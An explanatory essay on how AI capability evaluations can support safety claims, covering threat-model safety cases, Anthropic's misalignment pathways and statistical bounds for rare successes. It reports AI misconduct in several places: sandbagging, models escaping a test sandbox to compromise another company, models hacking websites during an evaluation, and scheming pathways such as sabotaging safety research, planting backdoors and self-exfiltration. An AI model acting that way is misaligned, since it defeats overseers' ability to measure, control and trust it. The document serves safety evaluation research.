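# Weaker notions of coverage for AI capability evaluation

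## Why AI abilities cannot be listed in full, and what a substitute has to deliver

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, rather than what it tends to do. Evaluators set the model a task, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a laboratory procedure, and record whether it succeeds. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes how the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie precautions and release decisions to the results of such tests, and how the EU's AI Act uses evaluated capabilities to decide which general-purpose models count as a systemic risk.

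A capability, or ability, is something that people can get a model to do with some combination of prompting, tools, repeated attempts, and perhaps further training. Elicitation is the work of getting the model to show its full ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. Evaluators observe performance and have to infer competence from it. Coverage is how much of what matters a set of tests has examined. Complete enumeration, which means listing every capability and testing each one, would be ideal. Nobody can do that for a general-purpose model, so evaluators have to ask which weaker kind of coverage could still support a claim that a model is safe.

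### Coverage in software

Software engineers can measure test coverage because a program has a countable number of parts. They count the lines that their tests execute and divide by the total. Stricter measures count decisions as well as lines. NASA's *SWE-219*, a rule for safety-critical software, requires 100 percent on one of these, modified condition/decision coverage. NASA illustrates it with a line of code that fires an emergency brake if a sensor reading exceeds a threshold and an override switch is off. The tests must make each condition both true and false, and must show that changing either one alone changes whether the brake fires. Three tests are enough, one with both conditions true and two with a different condition false each time. If the tests fall short elsewhere in the program, engineers know how many decisions are untested, and someone has to justify the gap.

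Covering all the code still leaves most of the behaviour untested. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It can perform 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion) different multiplications, and trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and proposed reasoning from a mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Code coverage also uses internal structure, but only to a limited extent. According to *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), testers rely on code coverage because they assume that inputs running through the same part of the code behave alike, so one can stand for the others.

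That assumption does not hold for neural networks, the programs behind current AI models. Their code is a fairly short routine for multiplying and adding numbers, and almost any input runs all of it. What the model has learned is stored in the numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that ten randomly picked inputs executed 100 percent of the code of every network tested but activated no more than 34 percent of the neurons, a network's elementary units. It proposed the share of activated neurons as a better measure of test coverage.

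That share has a denominator, but it is unclear what it counts. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) objects that a neuron, unlike a program statement, is not an independent computing unit, and that neurons' outputs often rise together. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes early experiments that found no strong correlation between this kind of structural coverage and the number of errors a test set found. The survey also lists coverage as a standard criterion of adequate testing for traditional software, but lists the criterion for machine learning as "unknown". This evidence is old and comes from networks far smaller than today's, though greater size hardly makes the counting easier.

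### Why no list of abilities is complete

Abilities are hard to count because tasks have no natural unit. "Can write software" could be counted as one ability or as thousands, such as writing a sorting routine in a given language under a given memory limit. Any entry can be split further, and nothing in the model determines where to stop. Entries also combine. If a list has only 54 skills, and a task either needs or does not need each one, there are 2⁵⁴ possible combinations. That is as many as the multiplications in Dijkstra's circuit, but testing one combination may take hours, while the circuit took microseconds per multiplication.

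Testing skills one at a time does not establish what a model can do when it combines them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model partly competent at the components of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt, and that evaluators can hardly predict when it will.

An ability also depends on more than the model. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, write a model's score on test item *i* as

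φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the underlying ability on that item and εᵢ is random noise. The terms between them are systematic shifts: s comes from the phrasing of the question, r from settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, and g from context such as the developer's standing instructions. Jo and Wilson argue that most benchmarks report an average as though only θᵢ and the noise were there. The dots stand for further influences that the formula leaves open. These make a complete list hard to write, because people keep inventing new ones, such as better prompts, better tools and better scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again). Each entry would have to pair a task with a set-up, and the list would have to cover set-ups that do not exist yet.

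The people writing the list also have blind spots. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might notice biological threats that humans miss. The list also grows as models improve. Apollo Research observes that GPT-4 has many more uses than GPT-2 had, so tests of GPT-4 must cover more uses.

Nobody can check every input of a multiplier, but people trust multipliers because engineers can sort the inputs into classes and explain why the inputs in each class behave alike. Evaluators could do the same with abilities if they knew which tasks a model would pass or fail together, but at present they mostly do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current models "jagged", since the same model can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. The endless list of abilities is therefore only part of the problem. Evaluators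 also lack a justified way to generalize from a few tests to the many they will never run, and a substitute for the complete list has to supply one.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model has an ability if there is some set-up in which it does the task. One success is enough to show this, provided the model really did the task and did not, for example, repeat a memorised answer. A model lacks the ability only if it would fail in every set-up, and evaluators only ever try some of them. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, but a claim that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause harm needs an upper bound. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) calls this asymmetry a commonplace.

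Barnett and Thiergart describe a case where a benchmark score was far below what the model could do. In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Buffer overflows are flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. In June, Google's Project Naptime put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when allowed repeated attempts.

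A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. A significant number of the 2,294 programming problems in SWE-bench were underspecified or impossible to solve, according to Apollo Research. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions refusals on policy grounds, website checks meant to block bots, and infrastructure faults. A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

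Lower bounds also have limits. If a model answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, evaluators can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but, as Barnett and Thiergart note, attackers do not draw their tasks from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. That is a nuisance for buyers, but the dangerous mistake in a safety claim is to underestimate the model.

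Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities and can, in principle, assess whether people could misuse an existing model. Misuse is easier to assess because evaluators need only find what attackers could find. Evaluators can also give themselves an advantage, for instance by testing versions without safety training or by training the model further on the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, leak or become public. Barnett and Thiergart also conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, reliably forecast the next model's abilities, or rule out harm from a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester brought out. In their view, more thorough testing would not remove these limits, because they are fundamental to any method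 that judges models by observed behaviour.

The exception for misuse narrows the claim from "fails in every set-up" to "fails in every set-up that a given attacker could find". This is a far smaller space, and evaluators might plausibly search it. Apollo Research is more hopeful in general and thinks that money, people and time could close the gap between the tests that exist and the tests that safety decisions need. But it concedes that evaluators have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried".

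Barnett and Thiergart deny that a failed test is, by itself, strong evidence that an ability is absent. This is compatible with Apollo Research's footnote, which adds that a failed test is some evidence. How strong the evidence is depends on the test. After a test result, the odds that a model has an ability equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result if the model has the ability divided by its probability if it does not. If a test fails to detect the ability one time in five when it is present, and a model without the ability always fails, then a failure divides the odds by five. A failure on a test that nearly always misses the ability would barely change the odds.

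### The parts of a safety claim

A usable safety claim specifies a harm, the conditions of use, the maximum rate at which the model will cause that harm under those conditions, and the period the claim covers. A claim like "the model is safe" is too vague to test.

The harm has to be defined precisely, because tests of closely related harms can give different results. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work itself. Someone making a claim about "help with biological weapons" could cite either study.

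Conditions of use cover who has the model, what skill, tools and access that person has, and which obstacles they still face. These conditions can change unexpectedly, and a safety claim that relies on them can then fail. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Any safety claim that assumed the models would stay isolated would have failed in this case.

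The claim needs a rate because no finite set of tests can show that something never happens, and because the tolerable rate is lower for a catastrophe than for a nuisance. It also needs a time period because set-ups improve, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo.

A linking assumption is what must be true for a test result to support a claim. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) found that developers leave these assumptions implicit in their safety plans. Developers assume that if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for dangerous ones, then the model probably lacks the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, and halt development where the justification is inadequate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026)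 proposes a similar check, in which assessors ask whether the measurements support the claim and which assumptions rule out other interpretations of the measurements.

For example, a hypothetical company offers a model online and wants to claim that the model will not enable untrained people to hack hospitals.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Harm | A person with no security training uses the model to break into a hospital's patient records |
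| Conditions of use | Online access only; users cannot train the model further; the weights stay secret |
| Rate | At most one such break-in across all users |
| Period | The first six months after release |
| Test result | Forty untrained volunteers each had the model for a week, and none broke into a replica of a hospital network |
| Linking assumption | Real hospitals are no easier to break into than the replica, and no untrained user will get more out of the model in six months than the volunteers did in a week |

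The test result covers only forty people and a replica. The company's claims about real hospitals and all its users depend on the linking assumption, which looks weak. Among a million users, some will be more persistent than any of the forty, and somebody may publish a better scaffold in the third month. A critic can now challenge each of these points, and the company can respond by giving the volunteers more time and better tools, or by narrowing the claim.

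Four substitutes for a complete list would each fill in that last row differently. First, evaluators can cover the known routes to serious harm by working out how a model could contribute to a stated harm and testing a step that each route requires. Second, they can sample from a chosen set of tasks and infer how the model would do on the rest. Third, they can treat general ability as an upper limit. If an overall measure, such as training compute or a combined benchmark score, is low enough, the model presumably cannot have the dangerous ability. Fourth, they can measure how hard they searched, in time, skill, attempts and computing power, and argue that nobody who searches less hard will find what they missed.

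## Covering the known routes to serious harm

A safety claim concerns a harm, so evaluators can start from that harm, such as an attack on a power grid, work out how people could use a model to cause it, and test only the abilities that those routes require. They can leave out most of what the model can do, such as writing sonnets, because it has no bearing on any serious harm. A threat model describes one route to a harm: who acts, what steps they take and what they target.

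A route to serious harm fails if any of its necessary steps fails. Suppose a harm has n possible routes, each requiring several abilities. To rule out a route, evaluators need to find one necessary ability that neither the model nor its user can supply. The model's other abilities then make no difference to that route, however they combine. At most n well-chosen tests are enough, and fewer if several routes share a step. Evaluators also have a reason to generalize from a few tests, because failure on a necessary step counts against every route that needs it, including variants nobody wrote down.

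### From total risk to the easiest routes

In November 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template that applies this approach to cyberattacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk. Such an inability argument has to hold even if the model has no safeguards.

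A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim that nobody can test directly. Goemans and colleagues make this claim testable by breaking it into parts or by replacing it with a claim about something similar. Each step depends on a side-claim, which is the method's linking assumption, that the parts cover the whole or that the replacement is similar enough.

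The broadest claim covers all the risk from deploying the model. Goemans and colleagues divide this risk into domains, such as cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but work through only the cyberattack domain. They state the tolerable risk in words because they think nobody can yet assess a numerical threshold reliably. Without a maximum rate, the claim is harder to refute.

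The cyber branch splits into conventional attacks, which use techniques defenders already observe and understand, and novel attacks, which would use unknown methods that AI makes possible. Developers can list the conventional routes from past experience. For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, with one plan for revising the safety case and another for taking the model offline in an emergency.

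A conventional route, called a risk model, combines an actor, a method and a target. Actors fall into seven tiers. The lowest is a novice without technical skills, such as a disgruntled worker with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The highest is a well-resourced state that can spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. Methods include exploiting software flaws, writing malware, and spear phishing, which means sending personalised messages that trick people into revealing information. Targets range from ordinary businesses to hardened national infrastructure. Seven tiers of actor, three methods and three kinds of target already give 63 combinations.

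Developers can avoid having to test every known route to serious harm by starting with those that need the least sophisticated abilities. The argument is that if a model cannot enable the basic attacks, it is unlikely to enable the advanced ones.

### One risk model from top to bottom

Goemans and colleagues consider a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, such as energy, water or health systems. This person might be a data analyst or an engineer with little or no knowledge of security. The next tier up is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. In the template, "uplift" means a rise of at least one tier. The developer claims that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level or above.

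Nobody can safely test that claim on a real power station, so the developer uses two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The player attacks a practice system to recover a hidden string of characters, which makes scoring automatic. The easier tasks involve locating a known flaw from a short description, and the hardest involve finding complex new flaws that existing tools miss. The developer then has to show, through expert judgement or experiments, that the exercises resemble necessary steps of the real attack or otherwise predict success at those steps.

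Evaluators base the pass mark on human performance. To tell which score amounts to a rise of one tier, they need to know how non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only an internet search. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure this by experiment, but they warn that volunteers may lack the motives and practical constraints of real attackers.

The model's performance depends on the setting. In a human uplift experiment, non-experts attempt the tasks with the model's help, while in an automated evaluation the model attempts them as an agent, alone or with occasional hints from an evaluator. The automated tests are relevant even to claims about human attackers, because a user with some technical skill could build an agent that achieves more than they would by asking the model questions in a chat window.

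Suppose the set for finding vulnerabilities has 40 tasks (the numbers here are invented). With only internet search, non-experts solve 4 and apprentices solve 14. Non-experts with the model solve 6, and the model working as an agent solves 7. The developer also has evidence that evaluators tried hard to bring out the model's ability and that the model was not sandbagging.

Both of the model's scores are below 14, so the model does not raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level at finding vulnerabilities. If the exploitation tasks give a similar result, the developer can set this risk model aside. If the other easy risk models also stay below their thresholds, the developer concludes that conventional attacks pose no unacceptable risk. The monitoring plan covers novel attacks.

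The evaluation measures only the model's scores on the proxy tasks. The conclusions drawn from them depend on three assumptions: that the list of routes is complete, that the harm requires the ability the proxy tasks measure, and that a model that fails on the easiest routes would also fail on the harder ones.

### Is the list of routes complete?

The list is complete at the level of conventional and novel attacks, because every attack is by definition one or the other. But the developer tests only for conventional attacks. Novel attacks include everything that nobody has thought of, and for these the argument depends on noticing harm after release and reacting in time. Goemans and colleagues say this might fail because the harm could outpace the monitoring and because a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the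 model, because anyone may have a copy.

The list of conventional attacks can also have gaps. A developer can support the list with published risk modelling and outside experts, but governments may keep some attack methods secret for national security reasons. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity agencies to reduce this problem.

Routes are harder to list when the model itself is the actor, since there is little past experience to draw on. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider AI systems that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They describe most tests of dangerous abilities as a procedure in four steps:

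1. Evaluators draw a graph of the relevant abilities, with arrows showing which abilities depend on or influence others.
2. They design tasks that measure the abilities in the graph.
3. They run the tasks and turn each result into a probability that the model can do that task.
4. They combine these into one probability that the model has the dangerous ability at the top of the graph.

In practice, evaluators usually leave the graph and the probabilities implicit.

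Coverage can be incomplete because the graph omits an ability or because a task is missing. Evaluators can do without a missing task if they know that failure on the existing tasks strongly predicts failure on it. They cannot do this for an ability missing from the graph, because they do not know what to predict. Balesni and colleagues recommend putting substantial resources into threat modelling, consulting varied experts and updating the graph regularly. They concede that no agreed procedure ensures that threat modelling is complete.

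The argument may not need a complete list of routes. An unlisted route does not weaken it if that route requires a step that the model has already failed. If neither a non-expert nor the model can find or exploit a software flaw, then together they cannot use one against a hospital, a bank or a port, even if the list omits some of these targets. An omission is dangerous if the route avoids every tested step. For example, the same non-expert might trick an employee into giving away a password instead.

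### Does the harm require the proxy task?

A failed proxy task closes a route to harm only if two conditions hold. First, anyone who causes the harm by this route must carry out a certain step. Second, a model that can supply that step will pass the proxy task. If both hold, a model that fails the task cannot supply the step, and without the step the route is closed.

If a proxy is harder than the real step, failing the proxy doesn't show that a model would fail the real step. For example, an exercise may require finding a subtle flaw in up-to-date software, while a real hospital may run an old system with published flaws. An easier proxy is less of a problem for a claim of inability. If evaluators have brought out a model's full ability and it still cannot break into a tidy practice system, it probably cannot break into a messy real one.

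A harm does not depend on a particular step if another path leads to it. Balesni and colleagues describe such a path for one of their own arguments. A developer might argue that a model cannot cause harm by scheming if it cannot reason about deceiving its overseers. But a malicious person, or another AI system, could train the model further to plant vulnerabilities in critical software. The model would then carry out a plan it could not have devised, and accurate tests of its ability to scheme would have missed the danger.

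The template's definition of uplift leaves a similar gap, because it counts a model as dangerous only if the model moves a person up a tier. A model that helped a criminal launch a thousand times as many attacks at the same level of skill would not count. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a framework that includes the scale and frequency of attacks. Until developers have one, a model could pass every test in the template and still greatly increase the damage from attacks.

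Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

The template addresses the complaint in *Declare and Justify* that developers leave the inference from proxy to danger unstated. Developers who follow it have to write the inference down as a claim and support it with expert opinion or experiments. Some side-claims still lack evidence. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that a set of proxy tasks is adequate if the choice of tasks and the pass marks are adequate.

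### Does failing the easiest route imply failing the harder ones?

The inference is sound if the routes can be ordered so that each one requires the abilities needed for all the routes before it. For example, anyone who can find a complex new flaw in a hardened system can presumably find a simple known flaw in a weak one. This assumption seems reasonable within a single type of attack. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short guide to the paper, describes a model that fails on the easiest risky actions as "very likely" to fail on harder ones.

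The inference is weaker across different types of attack, because current models' abilities are uneven enough that a ranking based on human difficulty could put the wrong routes at the bottom. For example, tricking a clerk over the telephone is easy for many people but may be hard for a model that only handles text, while searching a million lines of code for one mistake is exhausting for people but may be easy for a model.

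The ranking of actors has a similar weakness. A non-expert may fail because they cannot tell which of the model's suggestions are good or cannot carry them out, while an expert could do both. A model that fails to raise a data analyst to an apprentice's level might still save a team of professionals months of work, and no test with data analysts would show this.

Developers can fix much of this problem by not assuming that there is a single easiest route. Only some pairs of routes have a clear order of difficulty. If evaluators test every route that has no clearly easier alternative, they only have to infer that a model that fails on one route will also fail on the clearly harder ones. Goemans and colleagues leave room for this, since they ask developers to test "at least" the easiest risk models, in the plural. This approach requires more tests, and somebody has to judge which routes are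 clearly harder than others for the model.

### What review, revision and safety margins can repair

Developers who rely on threat models usually answer these objections with expert review, regular revision and safety margins. Review helps when someone outside the company knows of a route the company missed. It helps less with routes nobody has imagined, and reviewers trained in the same field may overlook the same things.

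Developers can add a route once it becomes known. This is adequate for harms that start small, such as a new kind of fraud, but not if the first instance is a catastrophe or the model's weights are already public.

A safety margin is the gap between a measured ability and the level that evaluators judge dangerous. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds because real attackers may have better techniques or training data than the evaluators. UK AISI adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. In the invented example, a score of 6 against a pass mark of 14 leaves room for error, while a score of 13 would leave almost none. A margin protects against errors in a score or threshold, but not against the omission of a route from the list, because a missing route has neither.

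The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If evaluators were 90 percent sure of each of the three assumptions, and the doubts were independent, they would be only 73 percent sure that all three held. The remaining 27 percent is the chance that at least one assumption fails, in which case the test scores would not give the support that the developer claimed. It is not the chance that the model is dangerous, since the model might be harmless even if an assumption failed.

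### Anthropic's August 2026 claim that its threat modelling is sufficient

Most developers assume, without arguing for it, that their threat models are complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for this as a separate claim. The report has three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment part, which concerns a model acting against its developers' intentions, makes eight numbered claims, the seventh of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient".

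A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains what the claim has to achieve. Anthropic divides the total expected harm from misalignment into three parts, which can be written as

R = R(listed) + R(unlisted) + R(engineered)

The first term is harm from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of eight listed pathways. The second, R(unlisted), is harm from natural misalignment that acts through any other pathway. The third is harm from misalignment that somebody deliberately built in. Claim 7 is that R(unlisted) is low.

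In four of the eight pathways, a model holds back effort on safety research, actively undermines that research, plants backdoors in code for future models to use, or poisons those models' training data. In two more, it escapes control by copying itself to outside computers or running unnoticed inside the company's systems. In the remaining two, it undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

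For the listed pathways, Anthropic breaks the risk into the probability of misalignment, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Nobody can estimate those quantities for a pathway they have not thought of. The LessWrong post summarises the argument for Claim 7 as Anthropic having thought carefully and listed the possibilities it could come up with, and describes this as unsatisfying.

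The claim has some support. The list builds on an earlier pilot report on the model Claude Opus 4, which *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes. The pilot took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine pathways. The list has changed little since. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, the 2025 version already included escape to outside computers, hidden operation inside the company, and sabotage at other developers and in governments. It also included leaks of Anthropic's own secrets, which are not among the eight pathways of 2026. One would expect a stable list if the search had found nearly everything, but also if similar people had searched in similar ways twice.

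Better support might come from Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being detected. If that is true, Anthropic would probably notice a model using an unlisted pathway too, because the claim applies to any pathway. The argument then depends on the monitoring rather than the list, and there is evidence that the monitoring is unreliable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that models had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

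The same critic accepts the eight pathways as useful and necessary but denies that ruling them out rules out other dangers. He contrasts them with a held-out test set in machine learning, which consists of problems that developers keep aside so that nobody can prepare for them. Anthropic built its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so success against them gives little indication of how the defences would do against an unexpected danger. This is a good objection to treating the list as a sample of all possible dangers, but it does not weaken the more modest conclusion that the listed dangers are unlikely.

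He also notes that the list leaves out honest mistakes, such as sloppy code, which Anthropic's misalignment threat model excludes. In his reading, most of the damage in the OpenAI episode that led to the break-in at Hugging Face was incidental to what the models were trying to do. Events outside the listed pathways evidently affected Anthropic's own assessment. It raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, although its framework does not deal with cyberattacks directly.

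Anthropic concedes four limitations in this part of the report. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. They might recognise tests more often than it believes. And misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. All four could make the estimates for the listed pathways wrong, but they don't include the possibility that a pathway is missing from the list.

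The outside reviews show how much reviewers' findings depend on what they can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the part that contains Claim 7 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They call their review relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, also drew on extensive non-public data. Its reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Expert review can thus correct how a company applies a threshold, which is easier than finding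 a route missing from the list.

### How companies choose which harms to track

A company decides which routes count when it words its thresholds, before testing begins. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. On the page cited above, thezvi calls substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. Making existing experts much faster, without replacing any of them, would be another path to the same harm.

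The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model crosses it. But it also means a serious route to harm can stay off the main list because evaluators do not yet know how to test for it. OpenAI put several other risks, including sandbagging and autonomous replication, in a separate category for research.

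For its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind identifies paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then looks for the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in them. The UK template's reasoning about necessary steps is similar. The framework's September 2025 version added harmful manipulation, while OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked risks a few months earlier. Both companies track cyberattacks, which Anthropic's August 2026 report leaves out of its three core threat models. The companies disagree partly because they differ on how severe a harm must be to count, so a list of routes that is complete under one company's definition could omit harms that another considers serious.

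## Sampling from a chosen set of tasks

Evaluators choose a task distribution, which is a set of tasks and how often each comes up. They test the model on tasks drawn at random from it, then use the success rate to estimate the rate for the whole distribution, within a margin of error they can calculate. Because the tasks are drawn at random, this method can also turn up failures that nobody expected, whereas threat models cover only the routes to harm that somebody has thought of.

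Testers can sample from a distribution of any size. Nobody can check all 2⁵⁴ multiplications that Dijkstra's circuit can perform, but a tester who picks 299 at random and finds them all correct can be 95 percent confident that the circuit gets fewer than 1 percent wrong. The tester doesn't need a list of possible faults or a theory about which inputs behave alike, because random selection justifies generalizing to the tests that nobody ran.

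A model that succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts can do the task, but it would most likely fail 299 attempts in a row. So 299 straight failures can't show that a model is unable to do something, but they can support the claim that it succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts in a given set-up. That may be enough for a safety claim, which needs a maximum rate anyway.

### Testing by expected use

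Software engineers had worked out this approach by 1993, when John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described it in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*. An operational profile lists the operations users carry out and the probability of each. If 60 percent of the calls through a telephone exchange are local and 0.1 percent are conference calls, testers choose their test calls in the same proportions. They can then use the failure rate they observe to estimate the rate customers will experience, and the faults they find first tend to be those that would have troubled customers most.

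Two papers from the same year, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explained why this does not work for very rare failures. Both concerned systems such as aircraft flight controls, where the target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Running ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 34 years, and any change to the software would mean starting the test again.

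Littlewood and Strigini also gave a Bayesian version of the argument. Suppose testers start with no idea of the failure rate and treat all rates as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability of a further *s* hours without one is t / (t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of getting through the next year. By the same reasoning, a developer who sees no harm in 10,000 test requests has about one chance in 100,000 of seeing none in the next billion.

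Testers usually have some idea of the failure rate beforehand, from the system's design or its predecessors, but Littlewood and Strigini thought such evidence far too weak to make up for the testing that can't be done. Butler and Finelli ruled out another way around the problem, running several independently written versions of a program and letting them vote. The calculation would assume that the versions fail independently, and nobody can verify that at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing.

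### The zero-success bound

Suppose a model has probability *p* of succeeding at a dangerous task on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it fails all *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators who want to rule out a success rate of p need a null result, meaning no successes, to be unlikely at that rate. With the usual limit of 5 percent, the condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

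Ruling out a success rate of 1 percent requires 299 trials without a success. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent requires 2,995, and ruling out one in 100,000 requires about 300,000. Each tenfold drop in the rate requires about ten times as many trials.

The 5 percent is an error rate for the method, not the probability that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators who follow this rule will pass at most one in twenty of the models whose success rate is at or above the limit. The share of passed models that are dangerous depends on how many dangerous models the evaluators test.

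The hypothetical company gave forty untrained volunteers a model for a week, and none of them broke into its replica hospital. If the volunteers are a random sample of users, the bound lets the company rule out a success rate above 7.2 percent. Among a million users, that rate would still mean 72,000 break-ins. To rule out more than one expected break-in, the company would need about three million volunteers, all of whom failed.

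### One-sided tests, early stopping and many abilities

Evaluators may want to allow for a few successes, stop early, or test many abilities at once. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt standard statistical methods to these cases in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They use a one-sided test for the absence of a capability. Evaluators set a limit p₀, assume that the model's true rate is at least that high, and reject the assumption only if it makes the observed result improbable enough. With no successes, the test gives the bound above. If the model succeeds once, evaluators need 473 trials instead of 299 to rule out a rate of 1 percent.

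Evaluators who stop whenever the results look good will pass too many dangerous models. The sequential probability ratio test avoids this. Before starting, evaluators choose an unacceptable rate, an acceptable rate and the strength of evidence they require. After each trial, they calculate how much more likely the results so far are under one rate than the other, and they stop when this ratio passes the required level in either direction. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that this gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This saves useful time on tests that take hours, but it does not change how the number of trials grows as the rate falls.

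Testing more abilities creates more chances for error. If a model exceeds the limit on all of twenty abilities, and evaluators test each at the 5 percent level, they have a 64 percent chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent among the tests. Each of the twenty then needs 597 clean trials instead of 299, and with a thousand abilities each would need 986. Most of the increase in total trials comes from having more abilities to test rather than from the correction. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer the Simes correction, which compares the strongest result with the strictest cut-off and weaker ones with looser cut-offs. Evaluators need neither correction to make the single claim that all twenty abilities are below the limit, because they would make it only if every test came out clean.

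Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had reported capabilities as absent after too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

### How much a clean result should change minds

Evaluators cannot tell from a confidence bound how much less worried they should be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates this for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Her calculations are about how often a model produces such outputs, but they apply equally to how often it succeeds at a dangerous task.

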